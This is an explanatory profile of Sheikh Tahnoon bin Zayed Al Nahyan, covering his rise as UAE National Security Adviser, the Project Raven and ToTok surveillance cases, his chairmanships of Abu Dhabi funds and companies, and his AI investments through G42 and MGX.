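# Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan: from security chief to AI financier

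## Who is Sheikh Tahnoon, and how did he become the UAE's security chief?

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the National Security Adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one of two Deputy Rulers of Abu Dhabi, the country's capital and richest emirate. He chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's largest sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), the AI group G42, the AI investment company MGX and the council that makes Abu Dhabi's AI policy. The companies he chairs also include First Abu Dhabi Bank (FAB), the listed conglomerate International Holding Company (IHC) and the private Royal Group.

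He no longer chairs ADQ, a state holding company for domestic assets such as ports and utilities. In January 2026 Abu Dhabi folded it into L'imad, a fund under his nephew, Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed. Bloomberg Government's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince* (2026) covers Khaled's new influence in the emirate's finances. Many profiles of Tahnoon are out of date on this point, including the biography published by IHC, which he chairs.

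### A federation led from Abu Dhabi

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. Abu Dhabi has most of the oil, and its ruler has always been the federal president. Tahnoon's father, Sheikh Zayed bin Sultan, held both offices from the federation's founding in 1971 until he died in 2004. Zayed's eldest son, Khalifa, succeeded him. Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon's full brother, had already been running the country in practice for years when he took over from Khalifa in 2022.

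Zayed married several times and had perhaps 30 or more children. Tahnoon is one of his six sons with Sheikha Fatima bint Mubarak. Emiratis call the six brothers the Bani Fatima, "the sons of Fatima". Mohamed is president, Mansour is vice president and Abdullah is foreign minister. Tahnoon and Hazza are Abu Dhabi's two Deputy Rulers, and Hamdan represents the ruler in the emirate's western region.

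Dubai, the second emirate, used to be a counterweight to Abu Dhabi, but during the financial crisis of 2008–09 it had to ask Abu Dhabi for a bailout worth an estimated $20 billion. Chatham House, the London think tank, says Dubai reportedly gave up some of its powers over foreign policy and security in return. A government reshuffle in 2011 then left Mohamed and his inner circle dominant in both fields. When Tahnoon got his first security post two years later, his own branch of the family was already in charge of the office he entered.

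### From the family's money to the security post

Tahnoon was born on 4 December 1968, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Tahnoun*. Andrew England (2021) gives the year as 1971 in *الشيخ طحنون.. ذراع بن زايد للتحكم في الاقتصاد وإدارة الملفات الشائكة*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* profile and one of the fullest accounts of his career. The earlier year is more likely, because the profile also says he founded a bank in 1992 at the age of 23, which fits 1968 but not 1971.

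In 1993 he was a business student in San Diego, California, where he took up Brazilian jiu-jitsu under the name "Ben". Shqipmedia's *Princi, spiunazhi dhe AI-ja* (2026), an Albanian article that draws on *The Guardian*, says he went home after more than a year of training. His official biography, as relayed by Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, begins his public life in 1996, when he became director of his father's private department, which managed the family's farms, palaces, property and foreign investments. A foreign executive with long experience of Abu Dhabi told England that anyone who wanted to do business with the family away from the palace went through Tahnoon. The bank he had founded later became part of FAB, and the Royal Group developed in the same decade.

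So he came to government as the family's money manager. From 2009 to 2013 he headed the Presidential Aviation Authority, which runs the fleet that carries the country's leaders. In March 2013 President Khalifa made him deputy national security adviser by federal decree, with the rank of minister, according to Emirates 24/7's *President appoints Tahnoun bin Zayed as Deputy National Security Advisor*. He served under his brother Hazza, who had been the adviser since 2006. Khalifa appointed Tahnoon to replace Hazza by another decree on 14 February 2016.

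England credits Tahnoon with nine years in the armed forces from 1991 and treats this as a reason for his 2013 appointment. England's profile gives no rank, unit or command, and the nine years overlap with his studies in San Diego, the founding of the bank and the start of his work for his father. He may have held a commission while he did these other things, but that is a guess. Emirates 24/7's report of the 2013 decree gives his brother Mohamed the title of general but gives Tahnoon no military title. The record includes a series of security posts but no known command.

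His next promotion came in March 2023, when Mohamed, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, named Hazza and Tahnoon Deputy Rulers of the emirate in two decrees (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, the UAE President issues*, 2023). Mohamed's son Khaled became crown prince in the same round of appointments, which settled the succession in Khaled's favour and gave his uncles larger portfolios.

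### What the adviser does

The 2016 decree in which President Khalifa appointed Tahnoon as security adviser does not list his duties. The text released by the state news agency WAM (2016) only has him report to the chairman of the Supreme Council for National Security and puts the decree into effect at once. Khalifa was the chairman, according to The National's *Sheikh Khalid bin Mohammed appointed head of national security*, so Tahnoon reported directly to the president. That article is mainly about a second appointment, made a day after Tahnoon's. Tahnoon's nephew Khaled, the future crown prince, became "head of national security", also with a minister's rank, so the two men shared responsibility for security from the start.

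The adviser oversees the country's security and intelligence work, and Wired's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune* (2025) calls him the intelligence chief. Details of what he does in the job have to come from people who have dealt with him. Former Western officials told England that Mohamed trusted him with the most delicate foreign business: relations with Iran, the war in Yemen, and intelligence cooperation with the United States, Russia and Britain. Kirsten Fontenrose, who handled the Gulf at the US National Security Council under President Trump, said he might visit Washington and then fly on to Tehran without anyone knowing beforehand. She doubted that any other Gulf state had an equivalent figure.

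Yemen is the best example of how he has used that trust. The UAE joined the Saudi-led war against the Houthi movement there in 2015. England interviewed a former American diplomat who recalled that Tahnoon was the first senior Emirati to raise the possibility of leaving, in 2016, because he had concluded that the war could not be won. The UAE began withdrawing its troops in 2019. The diplomat also had the impression that Tahnoon was uneasy about Khalifa Haftar, the Libyan commander whom the UAE was arming. These are one unnamed person's recollections, and they flatter Tahnoon, but they fit the practical, analytical man whom other foreign officials described to England.

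Tahnoon also broadened the role. According to the wealth magazine Spear's, on taking office he counted food supplies, energy independence and control over technology as matters of national security, alongside military defence. The UAE is a desert country that imports most of its food and depends on selling oil, so if a hostile neighbour stopped its ships, the grain shortage would be as much a security problem as missiles. A person close to Tahnoon told England that economic security is part of any state's national security, and matters more in one that is trying to depend less on oil.

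This reasoning turns company deals into security policy. In November 2020 ADQ, with Tahnoon as its chairman, bought an indirect 45 per cent stake in Louis Dreyfus, one of the world's big traders of farm goods. The deal came with a long-term agreement to supply ADQ with agricultural commodities. An ordinary investor might have bought the stake for profit, but for the national security adviser it was also a way to secure food, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive came first. The same difficulty recurs throughout his career, because the more broadly he defines security, the more of his commercial interests it covers.

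### Project Raven

Intelligence work under this system has also harmed people. The best documented case is Project Raven, a hacking operation that employed former American intelligence staff on behalf of the Emirati government. Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters exposed it in January 2019 with the help of documents and former team members. One of those members was Lori Stroud, who had worked at the US National Security Agency and joined Raven in 2014.

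More than a dozen former US intelligence operatives worked on the project from a converted mansion in Abu Dhabi. The Americans found weaknesses in a target's devices, built or bought the tools and prepared the attack. An Emirati colleague would usually launch it, which let the Americans say they had not done the hacking themselves. From 2016 the team had a tool called Karma that could break into an iPhone once an operator entered the owner's phone number or email address, without the owner clicking on anything. The targets included militants, but also the emir of Qatar, journalists and human rights activists. One of the activists was Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati whom a UAE court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2018 for insulting the country's standing.

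The project began under an American contractor, CyberPoint, and moved to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, around the start of 2016. That move led to a US court case over work done for the Emirati company between 2016 and 2019. In September 2021 the Justice Department charged three former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, with conspiring to break American hacking laws and the rules on exporting military services. The three men avoided trial by agreeing to pay about $1.7 million between them and to lose the right to US security clearances. American court records therefore document the hacking service, its government customer and its use of attacks that need no click. Most of what the public knows about individual targets comes from Reuters.

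Tahnoon's own part in the hacking can only be inferred from the offices he held. He was deputy adviser when Stroud arrived and became adviser early in the period that the charges cover, so he held a senior position over Emirati intelligence while the hacking went on. But the American prosecutors charged no Emirati official and published nothing showing that he ordered an operation or chose a target. It would be surprising if a man in his post knew nothing about the hacking, but that isn't evidence of what he did. There is a similar lack of evidence about his role in ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42 that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool, according to staff of the US Senate Banking Committee.

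In early 2019, after the Reuters reports, Anwar Gargash, then minister of state for foreign affairs, said that the UAE had a "cyber capability" and needed one in a difficult region, but that it did not target American citizens or friendly countries. His denial did not cover Qatar, which the UAE and Saudi Arabia had been blockading since 2017.

### The Mossad meeting and the war with Iran

Tahnoon rarely appears in public on security business, but on 18 August 2020 he received Yossi Cohen, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, in the UAE. Days earlier, the UAE and Israel had announced that they would establish normal relations. England calls it the first announced meeting between officials of the two states and takes it as a sign that intelligence cooperation would be central to the new relationship. According to The National's *Profile* (2023), Tahnoon spoke publicly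 in general terms about peace and tolerance, and about the need to seek expertise from other countries at a time of rapid scientific progress. The newspaper places the meeting after the signing of the normalisation agreements, known as the Abraham Accords, but they were signed in Washington a month later.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and Iran attacked the UAE more than it attacked any other country. Energy Connects' *UAE and Iran Meet Face-to-Face to Try to Deescalate Tensions* (2026), a Bloomberg report from June, counts close to 3,000 missiles and drones and at least 13 deaths. The UAE struck back several times. A ceasefire in April was shaky, the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed to normal shipping, and Abu Dhabi began to look for a way to coexist with Iran.

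Tahnoon was central to that effort. Officials of Iran's Revolutionary Guards came to Abu Dhabi in early June to meet him, a source told Reuters. Four sources said the UAE had agreed to unlock billions of dollars for Iran, according to the same Reuters report, which Dawn carried as *UAE to unlock billions of dollars for Iran, sources say* (2026). One source said that Iran would in return stop its attacks and rebuild ties, including intelligence sharing. Tahnoon coordinated the diplomacy with Qatar's prime minister, The Week (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. His underlying motive was commercial, because he thought the UAE's growth depended on a calm region. These accounts all rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on the main point.

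The thaw ended that summer. An Iranian delegation visiting Abu Dhabi on 11 August asked for help obtaining food and medicine and urged the Emiratis not to cooperate with American sanctions, according to Axios' *Witkoff meets powerful UAE official amid crackdown on Iran* (2026). The Emiratis immediately refused the second request. Over the next few days, the Revolutionary Guards stepped up attacks on tankers of the UAE's national oil company, and the UAE halted all trade and financial dealings with Iran. The two countries had traded $28 billion in goods in 2024.

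US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke to Tahnoon before announcing a new sanctions campaign against Iran, and at the end of August Tahnoon met Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, in Sardinia to discuss what to do next. Axios' sources attributed the decision to stop trade to Emirati anger over the tankers but did not say whether Tahnoon pressed for or against it, so his personal influence on the most drastic step of the crisis is unknown. Both Tehran and Washington clearly chose him as the man to talk to.

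He stayed in that role through the autumn. Taha (2026) reports in *H M Sultan Haitham receives UAE National Security Adviser* that he met Oman's sultan in Muscat on 30 September for talks on regional tensions and de-escalation. In mid-November he visited the emir of Qatar, whose phone Project Raven had once targeted. His delegation to Doha included the UAE's minister of investment, according to Gulf Times' *HH the Amir receives Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi* (2026).

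## Which funds and companies has he run, and whose money is it?

Tahnoon has chaired state funds, listed companies and a private conglomerate, Royal Group, mostly at the same time. The emirate of Abu Dhabi owns the state funds, ADIA and ADQ. The listed companies, FAB and IHC, trade on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange and have state, family and outside shareholders. His power as chairman of each institution depends heavily on who owns it.

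| Body | His role | Dates | Approximate assets | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADIA | Chairman | March 2023 to present | $1.18 trillion | Emirate of Abu Dhabi |
| ADQ | Former chairman | By November 2020 to January 2026 | $263bn | Emirate of Abu Dhabi, now through L'imad |
| FAB | Chairman | 2017 to present | $330bn (end of 2024) | State, ruling-family and public shareholders |
| IHC | Chairman | April 2020 to present | $117bn (end of 2025) | Royal Group as parent, plus other shareholders |
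| Royal Group | Head | From the 1990s | Undisclosed | Private, under the Fount Trust |
| Lunate (fund manager) | Not chairman; Mohamed Alsuwaidi is | Launched 2023 | $115bn, managed for investors | Part of the IHC group |
| Judan Financial (planned) | Named as future chairman | Announced February 2026 | $237bn under management, including Lunate's | IHC, its affiliates and new investors |

His chairmanship of ADIA is the easiest to confirm, because Aletihad (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported on 26 November that he had just led the board's second meeting of the year. IHC's leadership page names him as its chairman, as did The National (2026) in February. The evidence for FAB is weaker, because IHC's biography of him lists the bank but is out of date.

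### What a chairman can decide

When Tahnoon runs a state fund, he works under the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which supervises the funds and chooses their boards. The council also sets Abu Dhabi's policy on investment, the economy and oil. The ruler chairs it and the crown prince is vice-chairman under its founding law, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office summarises in *Khalifa bin Zayed issues law to establish Supreme Council*. Tahnoon has been a member since December 2020.

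The council put him in charge of ADIA in March 2023 by reorganizing the fund's board under him. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues a resolution* lists the seven members as Tahnoon, his brother Mansour, his half-brother Hamed, his nephew Khaled and three officials. Hamed is managing director, the senior executive post. Tahnoon can steer the fund's strategy and probably its largest commitments, but he can't sell it or keep its profits, and the council, on which Khaled outranks him, can replace him.

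Official accounts of board meetings make it look as if Tahnoon's job is to review. ADQ (2025) reported that when he led its fourth board meeting of 2025, on 19 December, the directors went through the quarter's results, record profits at Etihad Airways, a new chemicals port and the use of AI agents in ADQ's offices. A press release would not record an argument or a veto, so it is weak evidence of who made the decisions.

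Tahnoon chairs IHC and also heads its parent, Royal Group, a combination that can make a chairman very powerful. As a listed company, IHC still has to publish accounts, and its other shareholders are entitled to their share of the profit.

Royal Group doesn't have to publish accounts. By 2014 it had more than 60 subsidiaries and brought in over $8 billion a year, according to *Abu Dhabi's $275 billion secret* by Davidson (2026), who has also written a book on IHC. Its ownership is harder to trace. In September 2026 IHC confirmed that the Fount Trust was now its ultimate parent, and Aletihad explained that the change was made above Royal Group in the ownership chain. IHC said its beneficial owner, the person or people who ultimately gain from the shares, had not changed. *IHC confirms Fount Trust as ultimate parent after ownership restructure* (Essaid, 2026) notes that the company did not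 say who that was. Tahnoon is the obvious candidate, but the public record doesn't rule out that the trust holds shares for several members of the family.

### How the posts accumulated

Tahnoon began with First Gulf Bank. England's profile says he founded it in 1992, but the bank opened in 1979 in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates. He more likely took over a minor bank and rebuilt it. In 2017 this family bank merged with the larger, state-controlled National Bank of Abu Dhabi to form FAB. Tahnoon became chairman of the combined bank, in which the state was a major shareholder.

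He took on three more positions in 2020. He became chair of IHC in April, was running ADQ by November at the latest, and joined the new Supreme Council in December. He was already National Security Adviser. By the end of the year he also had a say in the emirate's investment policy, chaired one of the funds that carried it out, and chaired the listed company that often did business alongside that fund.

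In March 2023, the Supreme Council put Tahnoon in charge of ADIA, the largest of his funds. A few weeks later, Khaled became crown prince and Tahnoon a Deputy Ruler, which meant Tahnoon would probably never rule. Some observers had expected him to be next in line, according to L'Orient Today's *In Abu Dhabi, a new generation to lead a sovereign wealth fund*. That was plausible, since Mohamed had himself succeeded a brother.

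ADIA and the new title may have been compensation for the succession, since the timing fits, but no official has described them that way and Hazza received the same title. The safest conclusion is that Mohamed kept the throne for his own son while giving Tahnoon enough rank and money to remain one of the most powerful people in the country.

### From a fish farm to half the stock market

IHC began as a fish-farming venture called Asmak. It was one result of the UAE's 1998 agreement to buy French Mirage fighter jets, which obliged French defence contractors to invest in Abu Dhabi's civilian economy. According to Davidson, IHC's real growth started after 2014, when Tahnoon began to move Royal Group companies into it, often for one dirham each.

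A seller that also controls the buyer loses much less from a sale at that price than it seems. Suppose a parent owns 60 per cent of a listed company and sells it a business worth 100 dirhams for one dirham. The parent still owns 60 per cent of that business, so it has given about 40 dirhams to the other shareholders. If investors then value the listed company at twice what its businesses would fetch separately, the parent's 60 per cent is worth about 120 dirhams, more than the whole business was worth before the sale. Davidson offers another explanation, that sellers wanted access to IHC's network more than cash. That may be true of outside sellers, but it doesn't explain why Royal Group would sell so cheaply to a company it already controlled.

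Between 2019 and 2023 IHC's assets grew from $200 million to $72 billion, and its share price rose by 42,000 per cent. At the end of 2025 it had assets of 428.6 billion dirhams ($117 billion) and a profit for the year of 34.7 billion dirhams ($9.4 billion), according to IHC (2026). By April 2026 its market value was close to $275 billion, more than twice its assets, and it made up almost half of the Abu Dhabi exchange's main index. That month it agreed to take control of the restaurant group behind The Ivy and Annabel's in London. IHC aims to reach 800 billion dirhams in assets by 2030.

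Some of this growth came from reorganising what Tahnoon already had. In early 2024 IHC set up a holding company called 2PointZero with about $27 billion in assets, including parts of his empire, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Royal Sets Up New Firm to Hold $27 Billion*. It included the fund manager Lunate and a mining business that had just bought a stake in a Zambian copper mine. Two years later IHC announced that it would gather its financial companies, including Lunate, into Judan Financial. Judan was to be a private company worth around 100 billion dirhams, with Tahnoon as chairman, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder (2026). Investors who look at each launch separately could easily count the same assets more than once.

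Critics of IHC object to Tahnoon's conflicts of interest. Davidson writes of an "intelligence premium", meaning that Tahnoon hears diplomatic and security assessments as National Security Adviser and can use them as an investor. Davidson considers this IHC's main advantage but gives no example of a deal that depended on secret information, so it is grounds for suspicion rather than a finding. A more concrete conflict is that until January 2026 Tahnoon chaired both ADQ, the state owner of the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, and IHC, which dominated the exchange's index.

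A related complaint is that a group like IHC crowds out private business. An independent Emirati developer competing for land or a contract may face IHC, whose chairman also heads the country's largest bank and its largest state fund, and advises the president on security. Even if he doesn't intervene, lenders and officials may favour IHC, and rivals may decide not to bid. The harm is hard to measure because there are no accounts for businesses that were never started.

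One possible reply is Davidson's argument that concentrated personal control lets Abu Dhabi plan for the long term and move money faster than democratic governments can. Supporters also see IHC as a way to build industries that will outlast oil. These are good arguments that IHC can build large companies quickly, but they don't show that smaller firms get a fair chance. A high share price doesn't show this either, because investors would also pay more for a company with privileged access.

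### The loss of ADQ

L'imad appeared in 2025 and made its first public deal that October, when it bought 42.54 per cent of the property company Modon from IHC. IHC said it sold the stake to avoid having too much of its money in one sector. In mid-January 2026 the Supreme Council named Khaled as L'imad's chairman. On 30 January, six weeks after Tahnoon had led that routine meeting of ADQ's board, the council put ADQ under L'imad.

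He lost control of a large part of the domestic economy with it. The National's *Abu Dhabi to consolidate assets of ADQ under L'imad* reports that the combined group has 25 investment companies and platforms and more than 250 subsidiaries. They include Etihad Airways, the national railway, the main port operator, the utility TAQA and the food trader Louis Dreyfus.

ADQ still exists as a company after the merger, but under new leadership. AD Ports Group's *Investor Relations* page still describes ADQ as a unit of L'imad that owns 75.42 per cent of the port operator, and ADQ issued accounts for 2025 under its own name. Jassem Al Zaabi, who heads the emirate's finance department, became L'imad's chief executive. ADQ's chief executive, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, left the day before the merger to run Lunate.

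Officials described all this as an administrative merger. The council said it wanted a "sovereign investment powerhouse" with a wider range of assets, and stressed continuity. Analysts had given a similar account of L'imad two weeks earlier. In *L'imad Holding, Abu Dhabi's fourth investment pillar, will be economic diversifier* (Khan, 2026), a Dubai asset manager said that such funds exist to diversify the economy and earn income for future generations. His comment predates the merger, so it can't explain why ADQ changed hands.

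Others saw a transfer of power to the next generation. L'Orient Today compares L'imad with Mubadala, the state fund that Abu Dhabi created in 2002 and that helped Mohamed consolidate his position under his father. It suggests that Khaled is following the same path and says his rise sidelines Tahnoon, although it finds no sign yet of tension in the family.

The sizes of the two funds support the generational reading. L'imad had about $300 billion after the merger, according to Global Finance's *Abu Dhabi Power Play*, so it can have contributed only about $37 billion. ADQ was seven times as large and seven years older. The council folded ADQ into L'imad, though it would have been simpler to fold L'imad into ADQ and keep ADQ's chairman if the aim had been only to save on administration. The announcement did not mention Tahnoon, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund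 ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026).

Calling Tahnoon "sidelined" is still too strong. He kept ADIA, which is more than four times the size of ADQ, and two weeks after the merger IHC named him as the future chairman of Judan. He also leads the Investment Affairs Council, which examines the state funds' results under the Supreme Council. In June 2025 it reviewed ADIA, Mubadala, ADQ and the national oil company. A year later L'imad had replaced ADQ among the funds reviewed and Tahnoon still chaired the council, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs Investment Affairs Council meeting*. So he reviews the performance of the fund that took over ADQ, with Khaled present. Khaled has the higher rank and will probably rule one day, which must limit how hard his uncle can press him.

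### Adding up the money

Global Finance puts ADIA at $1.18 trillion and ADQ at $263 billion before the merger. In losing ADQ, Tahnoon therefore lost about 18 per cent of the roughly $1.44 trillion held by the two state funds he chaired. The effect inside the UAE was larger than that percentage suggests, because ADIA invests mainly in foreign markets, while ADQ controlled companies that Emiratis use every day.

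Published totals for his portfolio run from about $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and much of the gap comes from ADIA, which does not publish its total assets and leaves outsiders to estimate them. Zawya's *Sheikh Tahnoon is the chairman of UAE's $790bln wealth fund ADIA* gave that estimate when he took over in 2023. Semafor rounded the fund to $1 trillion in January 2026, and adding ADQ makes $1.26 trillion. Global Finance's higher estimate for ADIA puts the two funds at $1.44 trillion. Adding IHC's assets brings that to about $1.56 trillion, and including G42 and MGX, the AI companies he chairs, would raise it further.

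Davidson's figure of more than $1.5 trillion was also out of date when it appeared in April 2026, because it still counted ADQ, which Tahnoon had lost in January. ADIA and IHC alone now come to about $1.3 trillion. Adding the money that Lunate and Judan manage would make the total less reliable, since the same dollar could be counted three times. Lunate is due to become part of Judan, and ADQ was one of Lunate's first large investors.

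None of these totals is his personal fortune. ADIA's money belongs to the emirate, FAB's assets are largely loans it funds with customers' deposits, IHC has other shareholders, and Lunate invests for clients. His own wealth would be his share of whatever Royal Group and the Fount Trust hold, after their debts, and neither publishes that figure.

State and private money often meet in the same deal, so legal ownership doesn't fully show who benefits. ADQ invested in Lunate alongside Chimera, an investment company that Semafor also links to Tahnoon. As chairman of ADQ, he was responsible for the public's share of the venture while he had a private interest on the other side. The Modon sale sent money from the state to IHC's shareholders, whose largest beneficiary remains unnamed. Either deal may have been priced fairly, but an outsider would need the valuations and board minutes to check.

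## How did AI become central to his work?

Tahnoon's interest in AI began with chess. In the early 2000s he asked for a machine that could beat the best human players, and an Abu Dhabi company called the PAL Group built Hydra, a computer with 64 processors. Hydra's project developer, Muhammad Nasir Ali, called it a "passion project" in The National's *Chess monster gets human touch*. In June 2005 Hydra played six games against Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world. It won five and drew one, according to ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005).

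Hydra won by calculation, and could examine 300 million positions a second. It judged them by principles that its chief programmer, Chrilly Donninger, had written. The German grandmaster Christopher Lutz played against each new version and reported the positions it handled badly so that Donninger could improve the program, but fixing one weakness often created another. Donninger thought that nobody could teach a machine intuition, and that grandmasters who saw deep plans in Hydra's moves were imagining them. Hydra played its last game in 2006, and the project ended in 2009.

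In December 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, announced a chess program called AlphaZero. It started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing millions of games against itself, without Donninger's principles or Lutz's corrections. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program of the time, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from better judgement of each position. Some chess programmers complained that DeepMind had run Stockfish on poor settings, but AlphaZero also won a longer match under fairer conditions.

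AlphaZero had taught itself more about chess in hours than Hydra's team had managed to write by hand in years, and Tahnoon, who had commissioned Hydra, would have understood what this meant. His involvement in computer chess probably explains his early interest in AI better than it explains why he founded G42 in 2018. By then, governments and investors worldwide were putting money into AI, and he had been National Security Adviser for two years and had good reason to want software that could sort through large amounts of data.

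### G42, DarkMatter and ToTok

G42, short for Group 42, sells AI and computing services to governments and companies. Its businesses include Khazna, which runs data centres, the cloud provider Core42 and the data analysis firm Presight. Another G42 company helped develop Jais, an Arabic language model released in 2023. G42 has built AI supercomputers abroad with partners such as Microsoft and the American chipmaker Cerebras, according to TIME magazine, as quoted in *Tahnoon bin Zayed features in TIME100 AI 2025 list* (Reddy, 2025). Abu Dhabi's government has hired G42 and Microsoft to digitise its services.

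Peng Xiao has run G42 from the start. Before that he spent years in charge of Pegasus, a subsidiary of DarkMatter, the company that took over Project Raven. (Pegasus is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name.) When the Associated Press asked about this, G42 replied that it had "no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever" and did not answer further questions, according to the AP report on infonews.ca. That may be accurate about ownership, but G42's chief executive came from the DarkMatter group.

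The AP was asking because of ToTok, a messaging app that offered free voice and video calls. It quickly became popular in the UAE, where the authorities block internet calls on services such as Skype and WhatsApp, and people in other countries downloaded it too. In December 2019 The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool* reported that the Emirati government used the app to try to track its users' conversations, movements and contacts. The newspaper relied on its own investigation and on American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores, and Google cited a "policy issue", according to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019).

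A tool like this is simpler than Karma, which Raven's operators used to break into iPhones, because millions of people install the app themselves and give it access to their contacts, microphone and location. A former G42 engineer later told Wired that AI analysed all of ToTok's voice, video and text chats for activity the government found suspicious.

Abu Dhabi's company register listed G42 as ToTok's only shareholder, though Giacomo Ziani, one of the app's creators, told the AP there was another large investor he would not name. The register listed Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi as G42's sole director. Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, identified him as the public relations manager of Tahnoon's office. The register therefore links the app to G42 and, if Marczak is right, G42 to Tahnoon's staff, but neither link shows what Tahnoon knew.

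The companies and the government denied the story. In a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response from DarkMatter* (2020), DarkMatter said it had no part in developing or distributing ToTok. The UAE's telecoms regulator said that Emirati law forbids "unlawful interception" and that approved apps comply with it, according to Dawn's *UAE denies developing popular Mideast app as spy tool*. The regulator's statement doesn't rule out interception by a security service with legal authority to intercept calls.

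### Policy, money and construction

Tahnoon now directs Abu Dhabi's AI effort as head of three bodies. The AI Council sets policy, MGX invests, and G42 builds and operates.

Mohamed created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council by law in January 2024. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the council is responsible for developing and carrying out policy on research, infrastructure and investment in AI and other advanced technology. Tahnoon became chairman and Crown Prince Khaled vice-chairman. The first four ordinary members were Peng Xiao, Mubadala's chief executive Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the finance chief Jassem Al Zaabi and DarkMatter's founder Faisal Al Bannai. In 2025 Mohamed enlarged the council to seven ordinary members, adding the head of the national oil company and the then head of ADQ, according to Economy Middle East's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting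 Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*.

The council announced the investment company MGX seven weeks after its own creation, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) dates the idea to 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. Tahnoon chairs the council, which is a policy body, as well as MGX and G42. WAM named four men who attended MGX's board meeting with him in October 2026, and three of them, Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao, had also been on the council from its first day.

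This lets Abu Dhabi move very fast. If the council decides that the emirate needs a huge data centre, Tahnoon can take the plan to MGX for money and to G42 for construction, and as National Security Adviser he can discuss the foreign side with Washington himself. In most countries a ministry would have to find investors, run a tender and wait for a builder. Stargate UAE, which G42 and a group of mostly American companies announced in May 2025, shows how the system can work. G42 is building the data centre for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on an Abu Dhabi campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

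The arrangement that allows this speed can also give Tahnoon a conflict of interest. A rival that wants to build data centres in Abu Dhabi has to follow policy made by a council that Tahnoon chairs. He also chairs the rival's main competitor, G42, whose chief executive sits on the council. When the government buys computing from G42, Tahnoon has an interest in both the policy and the sale.

Khazna is the clearest case. It belongs to the G42 group, and MGX's first fund has also backed it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. An investor buying into Khazna wants a low price while its existing owners want a high one, and Tahnoon chairs a company on each side. Large institutions that invest in a fund usually insist on a procedure for approving deals between related companies, so MGX's investors may well have that protection,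 but outsiders can't check because the contracts are private.

Conflicts of interest between these businesses would hardly matter if the state owned all of them, but Microsoft has been a shareholder in G42 since 2024, and MGX now invests for clients on several continents. There is some oversight at the top, since Mohamed appoints the council and Khaled sits on it with his uncle, but it comes from relatives and protects the ruling family's interests better than a competitor's.

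### What MGX has bought

MGX has taken part in many of the largest AI funding rounds. The sums below are totals for each round or deal, most of which had many other investors.

| Date | Company or project | Total size | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6bn | Participant |
| January 2025 | Stargate, a US data centre project | $500bn planned over four years | Founding investor |
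| January 2026 | xAI | $20bn | Participant |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | Co-lead investor |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | Co-lead investor |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | Participant |
| July 2026 (completed) | Aligned Data Centers | About $40bn | Member of the buying group |
| Reviewed October 2026 | Databricks, a data software company | $5bn | Participant |

The 2026 figures for the three AI developers come from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. It also cites the data firm Dealroom's estimate that AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of the year. The four rounds MGX joined in that period total $237 billion, or 57 per cent of that amount.

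MGX's own share of this was far smaller. Shortly before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars. If its contribution stayed in that range, MGX supplied at most about 3 per cent of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised, a smaller role than its title of co-lead investor suggests.

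Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that by June MGX owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, giving the UAE more exposure to privately held AI developers than any other Gulf state. Because the three companies compete directly, owning stakes in all of them means MGX doesn't have to guess which will win. This offers less protection against a general fall in AI valuations, which would affect all three.

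The rest of the portfolio is physical infrastructure. MGX and the chipmaker Nvidia are building a large AI campus in France, according to Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*. MGX also founded the AI Infrastructure Partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and others to invest in data centres and the power they need. MGX, the partnership and a BlackRock subsidiary together bought Aligned, which has 51 data centre campuses, from the asset manager Macquarie (Macquarie, 2026).

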